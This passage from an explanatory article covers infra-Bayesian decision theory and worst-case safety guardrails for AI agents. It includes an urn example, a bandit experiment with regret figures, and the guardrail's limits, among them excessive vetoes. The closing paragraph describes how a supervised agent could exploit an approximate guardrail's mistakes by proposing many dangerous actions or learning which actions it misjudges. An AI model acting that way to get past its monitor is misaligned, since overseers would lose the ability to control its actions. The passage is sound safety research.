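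A hypothesis in this theory may describe only part of the world. For example, "driving slowly yields at least 4, whatever is on the floor" holds in many possible worlds, and the hypothesis is true if the real world is any of them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses of this kind. Each recommends an action for every situation, sets a minimum for what that action can be expected to yield, and places no constraint on the results of other actions.

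The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open. It can therefore rely on driving slowly without having thought of an oil spill, provided that driving slowly yields at least 4 on oil. Hansen and Sargent's robust rules can't cover an event missing from the reference model.

The agent can still use probabilities where it has grounds for them, averaging over those uncertainties and taking the worst case over the rest. Combining the two makes learning harder. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins 1 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and has to bet on red or black, winning 1 if it is right.

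Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, because the agent wins with all 60 black and yellow balls. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, because there may be no yellow balls. Suppose the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each hypothesis separately by Bayes' theorem. The chance of black could now be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Red has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan to bet on black, although nothing unexpected has happened.

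The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by remembering what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow. Each member of the hypothesis set values a plan at

λE[f] + b,

where E[f] is the expected reward, λ is a weight and b is an offset that stores the value of outcomes now ruled out. If there are B black balls, the offset is (60 − B)/90. A bet on black then has a value of B/90 + (60 − B)/90 = 2/3 for every B. The worst case for red is still 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

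So far, the theory has mainly produced mathematical results. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds on regret for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options using such hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues present what they describe as the first working learning agent of this kind.

In the main test, one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying lever occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for both possibilities. The Bayesian agents in the table assign a probability and choose whichever lever has the higher expected value.

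| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, because it kept choosing the lever that gave less reward.

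The Bayesian agent's prior also had to be very wrong for the agent to fail. The regret figures imply that pulling the trapped lever added 9.6 to regret on average, while pulling the worse lever in a safe world added 0.4. Once a Bayesian agent knew which lever paid more, it would have avoided that lever if it gave the risky world a probability above about 4%.

The test also doesn't address the problem that motivated the theory, which is that the truth may be missing from the agent's hypotheses. Here the hypotheses included both the safe and the risky world, and the Bayesian agent failed because of a poor prior. The software handles only small problems in which actions don't change the situation, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

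It is also unclear how useful partial hypotheses can be in a complicated world. A hypothesis can guarantee that driving slowly yields at least 4 only if it rules out everything that could spoil the result, such as a falling shelf or a driver who comes round the corner too fast. Such a hypothesis may be false, but one that leaves these events possible may guarantee no more for driving slowly than for any other action. A partial hypothesis is easier to get right than a complete one, but the agent still needs one that is both true and informative.

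### Too many vetoes and too much to compute

Under a worst-case guardrail, any theory in the set can block an action, however small the theory's posterior. Suppose 1,000 odd theories are just above the cut-off and each rules out 1% of actions, independently of the others. Only about one action in 23,000 would pass them all. Unfounded predictions of disaster on both sides of a choice can cancel out in an average, but not under a worst-case rule, so the agent may find no acceptable option.

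Blocking an action can also do harm, for example if the system controls a ventilator or directs ambulances. The 2026 guardrail accounts for part of this by comparing the harm from an answer with the harm from silence. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor like Cohen and Hutter's could demonstrate safe actions.

Computing the posterior is at least as difficult. The exploding bandit had ten hidden yes-or-no features, so the agent could check all 1,024 combinations. With 40 features there would be about a trillion, and nobody can list all the possible theories of a city's traffic or a person's health. The researchers hope to train neural networks to estimate the posterior quickly. Finding the cautious set is even harder, because the system has to search, for each proposed action, for the most alarming theory that remains plausible. The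 researchers suggest the system could work with partial explanations, much as people tell themselves stories about what might go wrong.

An approximate guardrail will make mistakes, and the agent it supervises may learn to exploit them. If the guardrail wrongly clears dangerous actions at random, at a rate of one in 1,000, an agent that proposes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learned which kinds of action the guardrail misjudges would need far fewer attempts.
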